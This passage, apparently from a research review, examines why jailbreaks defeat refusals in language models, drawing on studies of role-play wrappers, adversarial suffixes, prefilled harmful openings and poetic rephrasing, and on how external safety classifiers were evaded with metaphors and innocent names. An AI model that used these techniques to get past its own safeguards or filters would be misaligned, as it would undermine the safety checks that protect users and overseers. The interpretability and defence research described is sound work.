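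To narrow down where the failure starts, researchers can restore the harm signal while holding a later signal, such as the refusal signal, at its level in the failed run. If the repair brings back the refusal only when the refusal signal is free to change, it probably works through that signal. Researchers can also copy the poem's weaker harm signal into the plain request. If the model then answers, the weaker signal is enough to defeat refusal without the rest of the poem. If it still refuses, another part of the poem's effect may be necessary, or a backup mechanism may have kept the refusal in place.

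## Following the harm signal from the request to the start of the answer

A repair can restore a refusal even when it acts somewhere other than where the failure began, so it helps to measure the same signal at two points on its path, in prompts that defeated a refusal and in prompts that didn't. Chowdhury and colleagues did this in their role-play study. They compared harmful and harmless requests at the words of the request and again at the assistant start, then changed the models' states to see which ones affected the answer.

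### How the role-play study works

Chowdhury and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and paired each with a harmless counterpart. They placed both in four *wrappers*, passages of ordinary text that surround a request with a persona, a scenario, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer. The wording of the request stays the same.

The experiments covered four open-weight models from three families: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Averaged over the wrappers, refusal rates on wrapped harmful requests ranged from 0% to 10.4% across models and benchmarks. Qwen3 refused 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests but none of the wrapped ones, so it has no refusals of wrapped requests to use as a comparison.

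At every layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the request, and then over all the requests in a group. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a *contrast*. If $r$ is the contrast for plain prompts and $\delta$ is the contrast for wrapped prompts, the projection score is

$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\delta^\top r}{\|r\|^2}$$

The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain contrast in the plain contrast's direction, and a score of 0 means it has no component in that direction. The researchers calculated the score at the assistant start the same way, using the plain contrast from that position.

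Suppose the contrast at the request is (4, 0) in plain prompts and (3, 1) in wrapped ones. The score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 4² = 0.75. If the contrast at the assistant start is (5, 0) in plain prompts and (1, 2) in wrapped ones, the score there is 5/25 = 0.2. The wrapped prompts therefore carry most of the usual harm signal at the request but little of it at the assistant start.

The score does not depend on the second entry of each wrapped contrast. In the example, harmful and harmless requests still differ by 2 in that entry at the assistant start, so a probe might be able to separate them. A low score means only that the difference has weakened along the direction it has in plain prompts.

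The score can fall because the contrast gets shorter or turns away from its usual direction. It equals the ratio of the contrast's length to its usual length, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the usual one. In the example, the ratio is about 0.79 and the cosine about 0.95 at the request, and both are about 0.45 at the assistant start.

### The scores for reversed and retained refusals

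The table shows the scores averaged over the last quarter of the layers. "Reversed" and "retained" refer to whether the wrapper defeated the refusal.

| Benchmark and model | Request, reversed | Request, retained | Assistant start, reversed | Assistant start, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma-2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
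| AdvBench, Qwen3 | 0.76 | none | 0.07 | none |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3 | 0.88 | none | 0.09 | none |

At the request, harm scores are about the same whether the refusal failed or held, though slightly higher for failed refusals in Gemma and Qwen2.5. A weaker harm signal at the request therefore doesn't seem to explain which refusals failed. At the start of the answer, the score is lower for failed refusals in every comparison.

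Some of the retained groups were very small, and each group used its own plain contrast as its reference. To check whether this mattered, Chowdhury and colleagues estimated one common reference from separate requests and left out wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals. The gap at the assistant start was still 0.22 to 0.45, and all 18 of the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The 18 tests used overlapping requests, so they are not independent.

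The fall comes mostly from the contrast shrinking. For reversed refusals in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the contrast kept 88% to nearly 100% of its length for the plain request when measured at the request, but only 17% to 42% at the assistant start. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper compared, the contrast at the assistant start shrank more for reversed refusals than for retained ones, but it turned further from its usual direction in only 13.

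Answers that were neither refusals nor harmful help made little difference to the scores. For Qwen3, leaving them out of the reversed group changed the average score at the assistant start by about 0.001 on each benchmark.

### Reasons for caution about the two scores

Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries the signal. Part of the high score at the request follows from the architecture, because only the persona and the opening of the scenario come early enough to affect the model's states there. By the assistant start, the model has read the whole wrapper.

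The low score at the assistant start may also partly reflect the absence of a refusal. In the plain prompts, the model refuses all the harmful requests in these groups and answers most of the harmless ones, so the plain contrast at the assistant start includes whatever the model computes to prepare a refusal. When role-play makes the model answer the harmful requests too, we would expect that part of the contrast to shrink, whatever caused the refusal to fail.

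Qwen3's results are harder to interpret because it has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. It gave harmful answers to 91.6% of the wrapped AdvBench requests with this mode on and 97.4% with it off. The score at the assistant start was 0.07 in both cases. But with the mode on, the assistant start comes before the reasoning, so the score there can't show whether the harm signal grew stronger during the reasoning.

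### How the parts of the prompt work together

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of persona, scenario and instructions on 257 AdvBench pairs and 200 HarmBench pairs, keeping the system message the same throughout. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
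| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Adding the scenario raised harmful compliance by 5.4 percentage points for a plain request and by 39.4 points for a request that already included the instructions. The 34-point difference is the *interaction* between the scenario and the instructions. Including Qwen3 in the average makes it 35 points. With a persona present, the interaction was −9.2 points, perhaps because harmful compliance was already high.

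The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. If enough of those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either of these interactions could change sign, but the large effect of adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would still be positive.

The persona and scenario together left almost the same refusal rate as the scenario and instructions together, but harmful compliance was 15 points lower.

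The equivalent for verse would be to test combinations of rhyme, metre and metaphor, because the effect of each device may depend on which others are present.

### Repairing the state at the assistant start

To test whether the weaker signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the contrast to the states at the assistant start. For a wrapped harmful request with state $h$, the edited state is

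$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(r - \delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the best settings, Llama refused every request with all four wrappers on both benchmarks. Gemma's best refusal rates ranged from 76% to 100% and Qwen2.5's from 71% to 100%, depending on the wrapper and benchmark. In Qwen3, the best repair raised refusals by 100 points for one AdvBench wrapper but by only 0.2 for another.

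These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers built each repair from the same requests they tested it on and chose the best layer and strength afterwards. The best results also used strengths between 1.5 and 3, which could compensate for a fault elsewhere, because $\alpha = 1$ already restores the average contrast to its plain level. In the earlier example, with a plain contrast of (5, 0) and a wrapped one of (1, 2), a strength of 1 gives (5, 0), but 1.5 gives (7, −1), which has a score of 1.4.

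The researchers tested a related edit on 258 AdvBench requests that they had not used to build it. They measured how adding one part of the wrapper changed the average state at the assistant start, then reversed that change in the 258 requests. Without a persona, reversing the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance by 13 points in Qwen3, 37 in Qwen2.5, 55 in Llama and 72 in Gemma. Reversing the effect of the instructions reduced it by 11 to 35 points. With a persona, most of these reductions were smaller, and some were close to zero.

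The edit's side effects depended heavily on the layer. When the researchers reversed the scenario's effect in Llama, almost all of the rise in refusals of harmless requests came from one of the two layers tested:

| Layer and wrapper in Llama | Change in refusal, harmful requests | Change in refusal, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, military | +33.7 | +1.2 |
| Layer 12, red team | +28.7 | +0.4 |
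| Layer 13, military | +96.9 | +65.5 |
| Layer 13, red team | +77.5 | +67.1 |

The edit restored fewer refusals at layer 12 than at layer 13, but most were refusals of harmful requests. At layer 13, it seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general. The layer 12 result is therefore better evidence that role-play had weakened a signal specific to harmful requests, though it covers only two wrappers in one model.

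### Attention heads and MLPs in Llama

Chowdhury and colleagues next looked for the components behind these effects in Llama-3.1-8B, using the red-team wrapper without its persona. They ran the same request with and without the scenario, then copied a component's output at the assistant start from the run without the scenario into the run with it. They first tested whole attention modules and MLPs in eight layers, then individual heads in the most promising ones.

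For the scenario, replacing heads 4, 5 and 7 in layer 15 together reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points on the 258 reserved requests, with a 95% interval of 49.6 to 62.6. Refusals rose by 62.8 points. For the instructions, replacing the MLP in layer 10 had the largest effect, reducing harmful compliance by 33.3 points. Replacing heads 4, 13 and 22 in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5 points.

Replacing the entire attention output of layer 15 had an effect of 37.2 points, which is smaller than the effect of replacing just those three heads. Other heads in the layer presumably push the answer in the opposite direction. The random controls support this. Replacing one random group of three heads raised harmful compliance by 16.3 points, and replacing another hardly changed it. Replacing a third group reduced it by 37.2 points, but that group happened to include head 7.

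These replacements changed the refusal rate on harmless requests by less than one percentage point. But there was little reason to expect new refusals, because each harmless request received outputs from its own run without the scenario or instructions, where Llama rarely refused it. Even before any edit, only 14% of Llama's answers to these harmless prompts gave useful help, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so the test provides little evidence about whether the edit preserves useful answers.

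Copying outputs in the opposite direction had weaker effects. When the researchers put the three scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points. For the three instruction heads, it rose by only 1.2 points. The heads therefore contribute to the failure when the rest of the wrapper is present, but their outputs alone rarely cause it.

The layer 15 heads respond at least partly to a prompt's wording, so they may not be recognising fiction itself. Chowdhury and colleagues tested a similar distinction by comparing prompts that asked Llama to carry out an activity with prompts that asked it to analyse one. Llama refused all the sampled requests to carry out an activity, but gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of the analysis prompts. Moving the heads' outputs from the "carry out" prompts to the analysis prompts reduced harmful answers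 by 44 to 59 percentage points. But moving them between differently worded analysis prompts also changed the rate, even though both prompts asked for analysis.

The researchers couldn't establish how the components are connected either. On 32 requests, replacing only the layer 12 heads reduced harmful compliance by 34.4 points and replacing only the layer 10 MLP reduced it by 40.6, while replacing both reduced it by 53.1. If the MLP worked through those heads, holding the heads at their original outputs should have weakened its effect, but it didn't. The researchers also didn't establish whether any of these components affect refusal through the contrast that the projection score measures.

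### How JailbreakScope differs

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, followed seven kinds of jailbreak through five older models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna 1.5 series. They reach a conclusion that sounds quite different, arguing that jailbreaks work by making models perceive harmful prompts as safe, which would count as missed harm.

In Llama 2 7B, probes trained on plain harmful requests and harmless versions written by GPT-4 were close to 99% accurate on held-out plain requests from about layer 10 onward. The probes classified three jailbreaks, including one based on nested fiction, as safe at every layer. They classified others as safe in the early layers but harmful by the final ones.

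However, He and colleagues read activations only at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that they mostly track refusal. The probes' directions also point to refusal. When He and colleagues converted two of the three directions into words, the safe end gave words like "Sure" and the harmful end gave words like "cannot" and "Sorry". A "safe" reading may therefore mean that the model is about to answer, not that it has missed the harm. If so, the results agree with the low scores at the assistant start in the role-play study, and they leave the harm signal at the request unmeasured.

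He and colleagues also scored each component by how much its output favours a refusing word over an accepting one:

$$\text{refusal score} = F_c(x)\,W_U[:,w_-] - F_c(x)\,W_U[:,w_+]$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the output of component $c$, and the columns of $W_U$ convert it into scores for the refusing word $w_-$ and the accepting word $w_+$. If a head adds 3 to the score for "Sorry" and 1 to the score for "Sure", its refusal score is 2.

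In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to acceptance. The table shows their activity for some of the jailbreaks. A value of 1 is the refusal head's average for plain harmful requests, or the acceptance head's average for plain harmless ones.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Acceptance head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
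| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Evolved persona prompt (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

He et al. conclude that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal components and strengthens the acceptance components, but in their figures for this model the effects vary by jailbreak. The suffix and the rewritten prompts activated the acceptance head but left the refusal head fully active. The template prompts mostly weakened the refusal head and hardly affected the acceptance head. Nested fiction weakened the refusal head and activated the acceptance head.

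Across the five models, jailbreaks that the probe scored as safer also shifted these heads further towards acceptance, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Part of this correlation comes from the method. The researchers chose the two words from the probe's direction, then chose the heads by their effect on those words, so the probe and the heads are not independent measurements.

Unlike the role-play study, this study follows the signals token by token through the answer. In an example with nested fiction, the refusal head's activity stayed low throughout. In an example with a persona prompt, the head was strongly active at first and the model began to refuse, but the activity then faded and the model complied. Measuring only at the assistant start would have missed that change.

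The two studies also identify different components, but they don't necessarily disagree. The refusal score measures only what a component contributes directly to the choice of word, so it tends to pick out late layers. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how a replacement changed the whole answer. This method can also reveal earlier components that act through later ones, as Frank's gate head does.

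### Studies of attention in other jailbreaks

If the harm signal is present at the request but weak at the assistant start, attention may be the cause. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful suffix jailbreaks, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. The jailbreaks failed almost every time when they blocked the suffix's path to the template tokens before the answer, but only occasionally when they blocked its path to the answer's opening words.

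Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix works only by making the answer begin with "Sure". They supplied a compliant opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffix's influence on the template tokens does more than determine the first word.

They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token, using a measure with the same form as the projection score. For example, if the suffix adds (3, 1) and the request adds (1, −1), the total output is (4, 0), so the suffix contributes 12/16 = 0.75 and the request contributes 4/16 = 0.25. In an example with a successful suffix, the request's contribution began to fall after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

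As in the role-play result, the request is still there but has less influence on the states just before the answer, though the extent differs. The optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak instruction. A jailbreak in ordinary language may need much less of the model's attention, or may work in another way.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) makes the broader claim that attention shifts away from the unsafe part of the prompt across different models and jailbreak methods. It also links the success of two defences to how well they restore that attention. But both defences alter the user's prompt, so they may also disrupt a jailbreak in other ways, and the restored attention could be a side effect.

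He and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who found a few attention heads whose removal sharply reduces safety, and Huang and colleagues, who showed that strengthening or weakening such components changes how often jailbreaks succeed. These findings make it plausible that a prompt could defeat refusal through a few heads, but they don't show that jailbreaks in ordinary language do so.

The role-play, suffix and *JailbreakScope* studies all found that jailbreaks change the model's states at the last tokens before the answer. Interventions in the role-play and suffix studies show that these states affect whether the model refuses. The three studies used different models and jailbreaks, and they did not identify the same set of heads.

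### Why verse may behave differently

In the role-play study, the plain and wrapped prompts contain the same dangerous words, so one would expect a high score at the request. A poem changes those words, so the harm signal could already be weak at the request, as it was for many of the persuasion prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested.

The suffix studies have a similar limitation. A suffix is separate text that competes for attention with the request, but in a poem the request and the style are in the same words. Researchers could still test whether attention moves from the lines that convey the harm to the others, but they would first have to decide which lines convey it.

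The projection score can understate the harm signal in verse because Chowdhury and colleagues average over every token of the request. Suppose a prose request has 10 tokens with a contrast of 4 each, for an average of 4. In a 40-token poem, 10 tokens might have the same contrast and the other 30 none. The average would be 1 and the score 0.25, even though the signal is just as strong where it occurs. Measuring at the last token of the request avoids this dilution, provided the model has gathered the request's meaning there.

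The start of the assistant's turn is easier to compare because its tokens are the same after a poem as after prose. Researchers could copy the outputs of the layer 15 heads from the prose run into the poem run, and do the same for a matched harmless request. If the model then refused the harmful poem but not the harmless one, the failures under verse and role-play would probably share a late step. Researchers would still need to measure the harm signal within the poem to learn whether it had weakened before that step.

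## Separating refusal lost during generation from failures of external filters

If the harm signal at the request and the refusal signal at the start of the assistant's turn both look normal, the cause of the harmful answer must come later. Bisconti and colleagues' term "decoding-time filters" could refer to the rule the software uses to pick tokens, the way the model continues an answer once it has begun, or an external filter.

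### How the choice of tokens can lose a refusal

At each step, greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, after the temperature $T$ has adjusted them:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ at temperature 1. Suppose a model responding to a poem has a 0.6 probability of opening with a refusal and a 0.4 probability of opening with compliance, that each opening is a single token, and that the opening determines the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding always refuses. Sampling complies in 40% of runs at temperature 1, 31% at temperature 0.5, and 45% at temperature 2. Over five runs at temperature 1, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. Bisconti and colleagues ran each prompt once with fixed sampling settings, so their results can't show whether a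 particular poem defeats a model reliably or only occasionally.

The software applies the same decoding rule to prose and verse, so the rule can't by itself explain why the model refuses verse less often. If the refusing opening has a probability of 0.95 for the plain request and 0.6 for the poem, a model sampled at temperature 1 complies with the plain request 5% of the time and the poem 40% of the time, but refuses both under greedy decoding. If the poem lowers the probability to 0.45, the model complies every time under greedy decoding. The poem changes the probabilities before the software applies the rule, which only determines how that change affects the answers.

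To test for this kind of loss, researchers can add up the first-token probabilities of the refusing openings, sample perhaps 100 answers at the same temperature, and label each answer in full. If the refusing openings total 0.6 and about 60 answers are refusals (allowing for sampling error, about 50 to 70), the choice of opening accounts for the results. If only 20 are refusals, many answers probably began as refusals and changed later. Researchers can confirm this by reading the answers that opened with a refusal.

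A first token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer, so comparing openings of several tokens is safer. The probability of "I cannot" is the probability of "I" multiplied by the probability of "cannot" after "I", so values of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.63. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, and the comparison should use the probabilities that remain.

### Why an answer tends to continue as it began

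An unlucky first token would matter less if the model could recover from it. In 2024, the researchers behind *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argued that models often can't, because safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. They split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

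The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product small by lowering only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never starts the harmful answer but would always finish it if given its first token.

The paper traces this to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning for them to penalise.

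The researchers tested the idea with *supplied openings*, writing the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves and letting the model continue. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 42% of the time after 5 supplied tokens and 57% after 40. They then trained it further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. The rates fell to 3% and 5%. Varying the sampling settings in search of a harmful answer had succeeded for 55% of requests in one test set, and after the extra training it succeeded for 11%. So sampling had been dangerous partly because the model did not correct a bad start later in the answer.

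Later models had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 tokens of harmful opening could cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token opening. Training on recoveries seems to delay the failure rather than prevent it. With 500-token openings, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version.

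*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at each position in an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models after staged training, compared with 3.3 after a standard method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. The models trained in stages also resisted supplied openings better. Stronger suppression later in the answer is a plausible reason, although other differences between the two kinds of training could also contribute.

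Text continuation also helps sustain refusals, which probably explains why starting the response with a refusal phrase made even models without safety training safer. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model that opens with a clear refusal will therefore usually keep refusing. It can still switch to complying, as in the persona example in *JailbreakScope*, but failures are likely to be more common at the opening than after it.

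### Where a supplied opening takes hold

In a July 2026 preprint, Kwon looked for the part of the answer in which a supplied opening stops the model from refusing. A short, agreeable opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added a harm direction to the model's states over different parts of the answer, all within the supplied words and the next 18 tokens.

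| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| One token at the onset | 9% |

The first half contains the supplied words and about seven tokens that the model wrote. When Kwon changed only the model's own tokens, refusals stayed at 3% or below. The signal therefore had to reach the states at the supplied words, and extending it over the next few tokens made it more effective.

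Part of the effect wasn't specific to harm. In another run at the same layer and strength, the harm direction brought refusals to 48%, while random directions of the same size averaged 14%, and one reached 60%. Kwon also took the direction from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly track refusal, so some of what Kwon restored may have been a refusal signal rather than a harm signal.

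A more drastic intervention replaced the whole state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful requests. This restored refusal in every case, but so did an average state from harmless requests, so the result was misleading. The replacement had disrupted the continuation, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

Kwon tested separately whether the supplied opening suppresses a safety mechanism or just sets the direction of the text. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the opening raised refusals from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead, refusals were 1%. In the base model, the same test reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control stayed at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

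A base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so this control points to ordinary text continuation as the cause. Safety training appears to matter mainly when the opening's influence weakens. The safety-trained model then moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusing words as the base model did.

Kwon, a single independent author, ran most of the experiments on models of at most 3.8 billion parameters and identified refusals with a list of stock phrases. The safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model still refused 24% of requests after the supplied opening, and blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals for the rest. The basic failure doesn't depend on greedy decoding, since at temperature 0.7 the model refused every plain request and none with the opening. But at that temperature the harm direction restored only 21% of refusals, compared with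 50% under greedy decoding.

A supplied opening comes after the request, so unlike verse, it can't affect the model's internal states as it processes the request. In a stylistic bypass, the model also writes the complying opening itself. Kwon's results help explain why the model continues to comply after that opening, but not why it wrote the opening.

Researchers can separate these two questions by exchanging openings between matched prompts. First they take the opening of the model's harmful answer to the poem and place it after the plain request. If the model continues the harmful answer, the opening was enough, and researchers should look again at what happened before the first word. If the model goes back to refusing, the poem must also be affecting later tokens. They then take the opening of the model's refusal of the plain request and place it after the poem. If the model abandons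 the refusal much more often after the poem than after the plain request, it is losing refusals during generation.

### Harm that becomes readable during the answer

A model may detect harm only after it has begun to answer. Zhang and colleagues reinserted the assistant-start tokens at intervals within the answer and trained probes on the model's states there. These probes separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, consistently better than probes on the last word the model had written. When the model continued from the reinserted tokens, it often refused. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token harmful opening.

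Once the model has generated part of a harmful answer, its context includes that text as well as the request. If a poem only implies something dangerous and the answer spells it out, a strong harm signal at token 200 may come from the answer alone, so it doesn't show that the model detected the harm in the poem. Researchers should therefore report where they took each reading, and treat only those from before the first word of the answer as evidence about the request.

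### What external classifiers read

External classifiers can fail even if nothing has changed inside the model. An *input classifier* screens the prompt and an *output classifier* screens the answer. Anthropic's first system of this kind, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used both. Its developers chose an output classifier design that did less well in their tests, because it simplified checking an answer while the model was still writing it.

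An output classifier that doesn't see the prompt can miss harm expressed in figurative language. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers got past such a classifier by having the model answer in metaphors or use innocent names for dangerous things. The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt and checks new tokens in batches. Testers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts against the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier one. That is about half the rate, but the new system's rate is based on only two failures, and the two systems protected different Claude models.

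Some newer filters read the protected model's activations instead of the text alone. In Anthropic's later system, a linear probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual word doesn't trigger it. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier based on a smaller Claude model, and the system combines the two scores:

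$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model for less than 10% of prompts.

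A filter that probes the model's activations depends on how the model represents the request. If verse weakens the harm signal inside the model, the probe may miss the harm for the same reason the model does, whereas a separate classifier processes the text independently. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. A poem that only the separate classifier catches would therefore hint that the model missed the harm, but the probe may simply have seen too little verse in training. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that their improvements to the probes did little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

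These filters also have a narrow scope. Anthropic's study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covers cyberattacks. Bisconti and colleagues' converted poems cover 12 kinds of hazard, including defamation and breaches of privacy. A weapons filter has not failed if it does not flag a model's help with defamation.

### Logging each component's verdict

To separate a filter's errors from the model's, researchers need a record of what each component did. The table gives invented results for one request sent to three systems. Every component ran to the end, so "model's own answer" is what the model wrote before any filter could act. The last column shows what a user would normally see.

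| System and prompt | Input classifier | Model's own answer | Output classifier | User sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | Flags | Harmful | Flags | Blocked |
| A, verse | Passes | Harmful | Passes | Harmful answer |
| B, plain | Passes | Refusal | Passes | Refusal |
| B, verse | Passes | Harmful | Passes | Harmful answer |
| C, plain | Passes | Refusal | Passes | Refusal |
| C, verse | Passes | Harmful | Flags | Blocked |

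From outside, A and B look alike because both decline the plain request and answer the poem. The model in A never refused anything, and its filters missed the poem, whereas the model in B refused the plain request but answered the poem. An outside test would count System C as safe, even though its model failed in the same way as B's.

The output classifier in B also missed a harmful answer, but the log isn't enough to tell whether verse caused this error, because the classifier received only a refusal in the plain run. Researchers can check by giving it the same harmful content in plain prose. If it flags the prose but passes the verse, the style caused the classifier's error as well as the model's failure to refuse.

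Every component needs to run, because an input classifier that blocks a prompt would otherwise prevent the model from answering. The log should distinguish "passed" from "not run", particularly in a system where the second classifier receives only what the first one sends it. It should also keep each score separately. In Anthropic's formula, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 combine to 0.65, so with a cutoff of zero the system would flag an exchange that the classifier alone would pass. For classifiers that work during generation, the log should also record when they flagged the answer, since the user may already have received part of it.

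Zhang and colleagues' results show that a filter can flag a harmful conversation even when the model fails to refuse. After the 500-token openings that almost always defeated Gemma 2 9B, IBM's safety classifier, Granite Guardian, still flagged 96% to nearly 100% of the conversations, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 91% to 95%. Llama Guard 4 also flagged 13% of the questions in MMLU, a harmless test of general knowledge, so filters should be tested on harmless prompts too.

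### Why locally run models are easier to diagnose

A commercial interface usually returns only the final text. A short refusal may come from the model or from a filter that replaced the model's answer. Unless the provider reports why an answer stopped, a tester can't tell which. Without token probabilities, the tester can't run the sampling test either. Bisconti and colleagues used standard interfaces with each provider's default safety settings, so their figures for closed models describe the whole service, including any filter that was active.

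Using an open-weight model doesn't remove this problem if another company hosts it. Researchers can instead download the weights and run them on their own machines, using software that adds no classifier. If that copy refuses the plain request but answers the poem, the model produced both responses itself, so a filter error can't be the cause. Greedy decoding also rules out random token choice, which leaves the model's own processing before or during the answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded attention in an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to some harmful poems.

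The argument applies only to the copy of the model the researchers ran. A hosted version may have a different system message or chat template, or may use compressed weights, and a closed service may rely on a filter for refusals that the local model makes by itself. A local result shows that verse can defeat refusal without any filter error, but the same poem could get past a commercial service because the filter missed it.

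## What has been measured on poetic prompts

The most direct internal measurements on harmful verse come from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the group behind the original poetry study, published them in May 2026. Federico Pierucci, a co-author of both studies, had told the German broadcaster DW that the team wanted to find out whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor matters most.

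The main dataset has 1,197 harmful prose prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and 1,200 verse versions written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Sorokoletova and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off and always selected the most probable next token. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked the labels. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 125 of the prose prompts (10.44%) and 563 of the poems (46.92%).

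At least 435 requests must have received a safe answer in prose and an unsafe one in verse, even if every request answered unsafely in prose was also answered unsafely in verse. But the "safe" label covers harmless answers as well as refusals, so we don't know how many requests were refused in prose and then answered unsafely in verse.

The two sets of prompts also differ in more than style. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to make each poem ask for practical guidance and set a condition on the form of the answer. The prose prompts don't necessarily do either. Chowdhury and colleagues found that instructions about the answer raised harmful compliance even without a persona or a scenario, so some of the increase from 10% to 47% may come from these additions.

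### Changing one poetic device at a time

Sorokoletova and colleagues edited 30 pairs of prompts one poetic device at a time. They removed the device from poems that had received unsafe answers and added it to prose prompts that had received safe ones. The answer's safety label changed in about 16% of cases on average. Removing rhyme, for example, made the answers to 5 of the 30 poems safe. They then tested combinations of devices and concluded that no single device is necessary or sufficient for a bypass.

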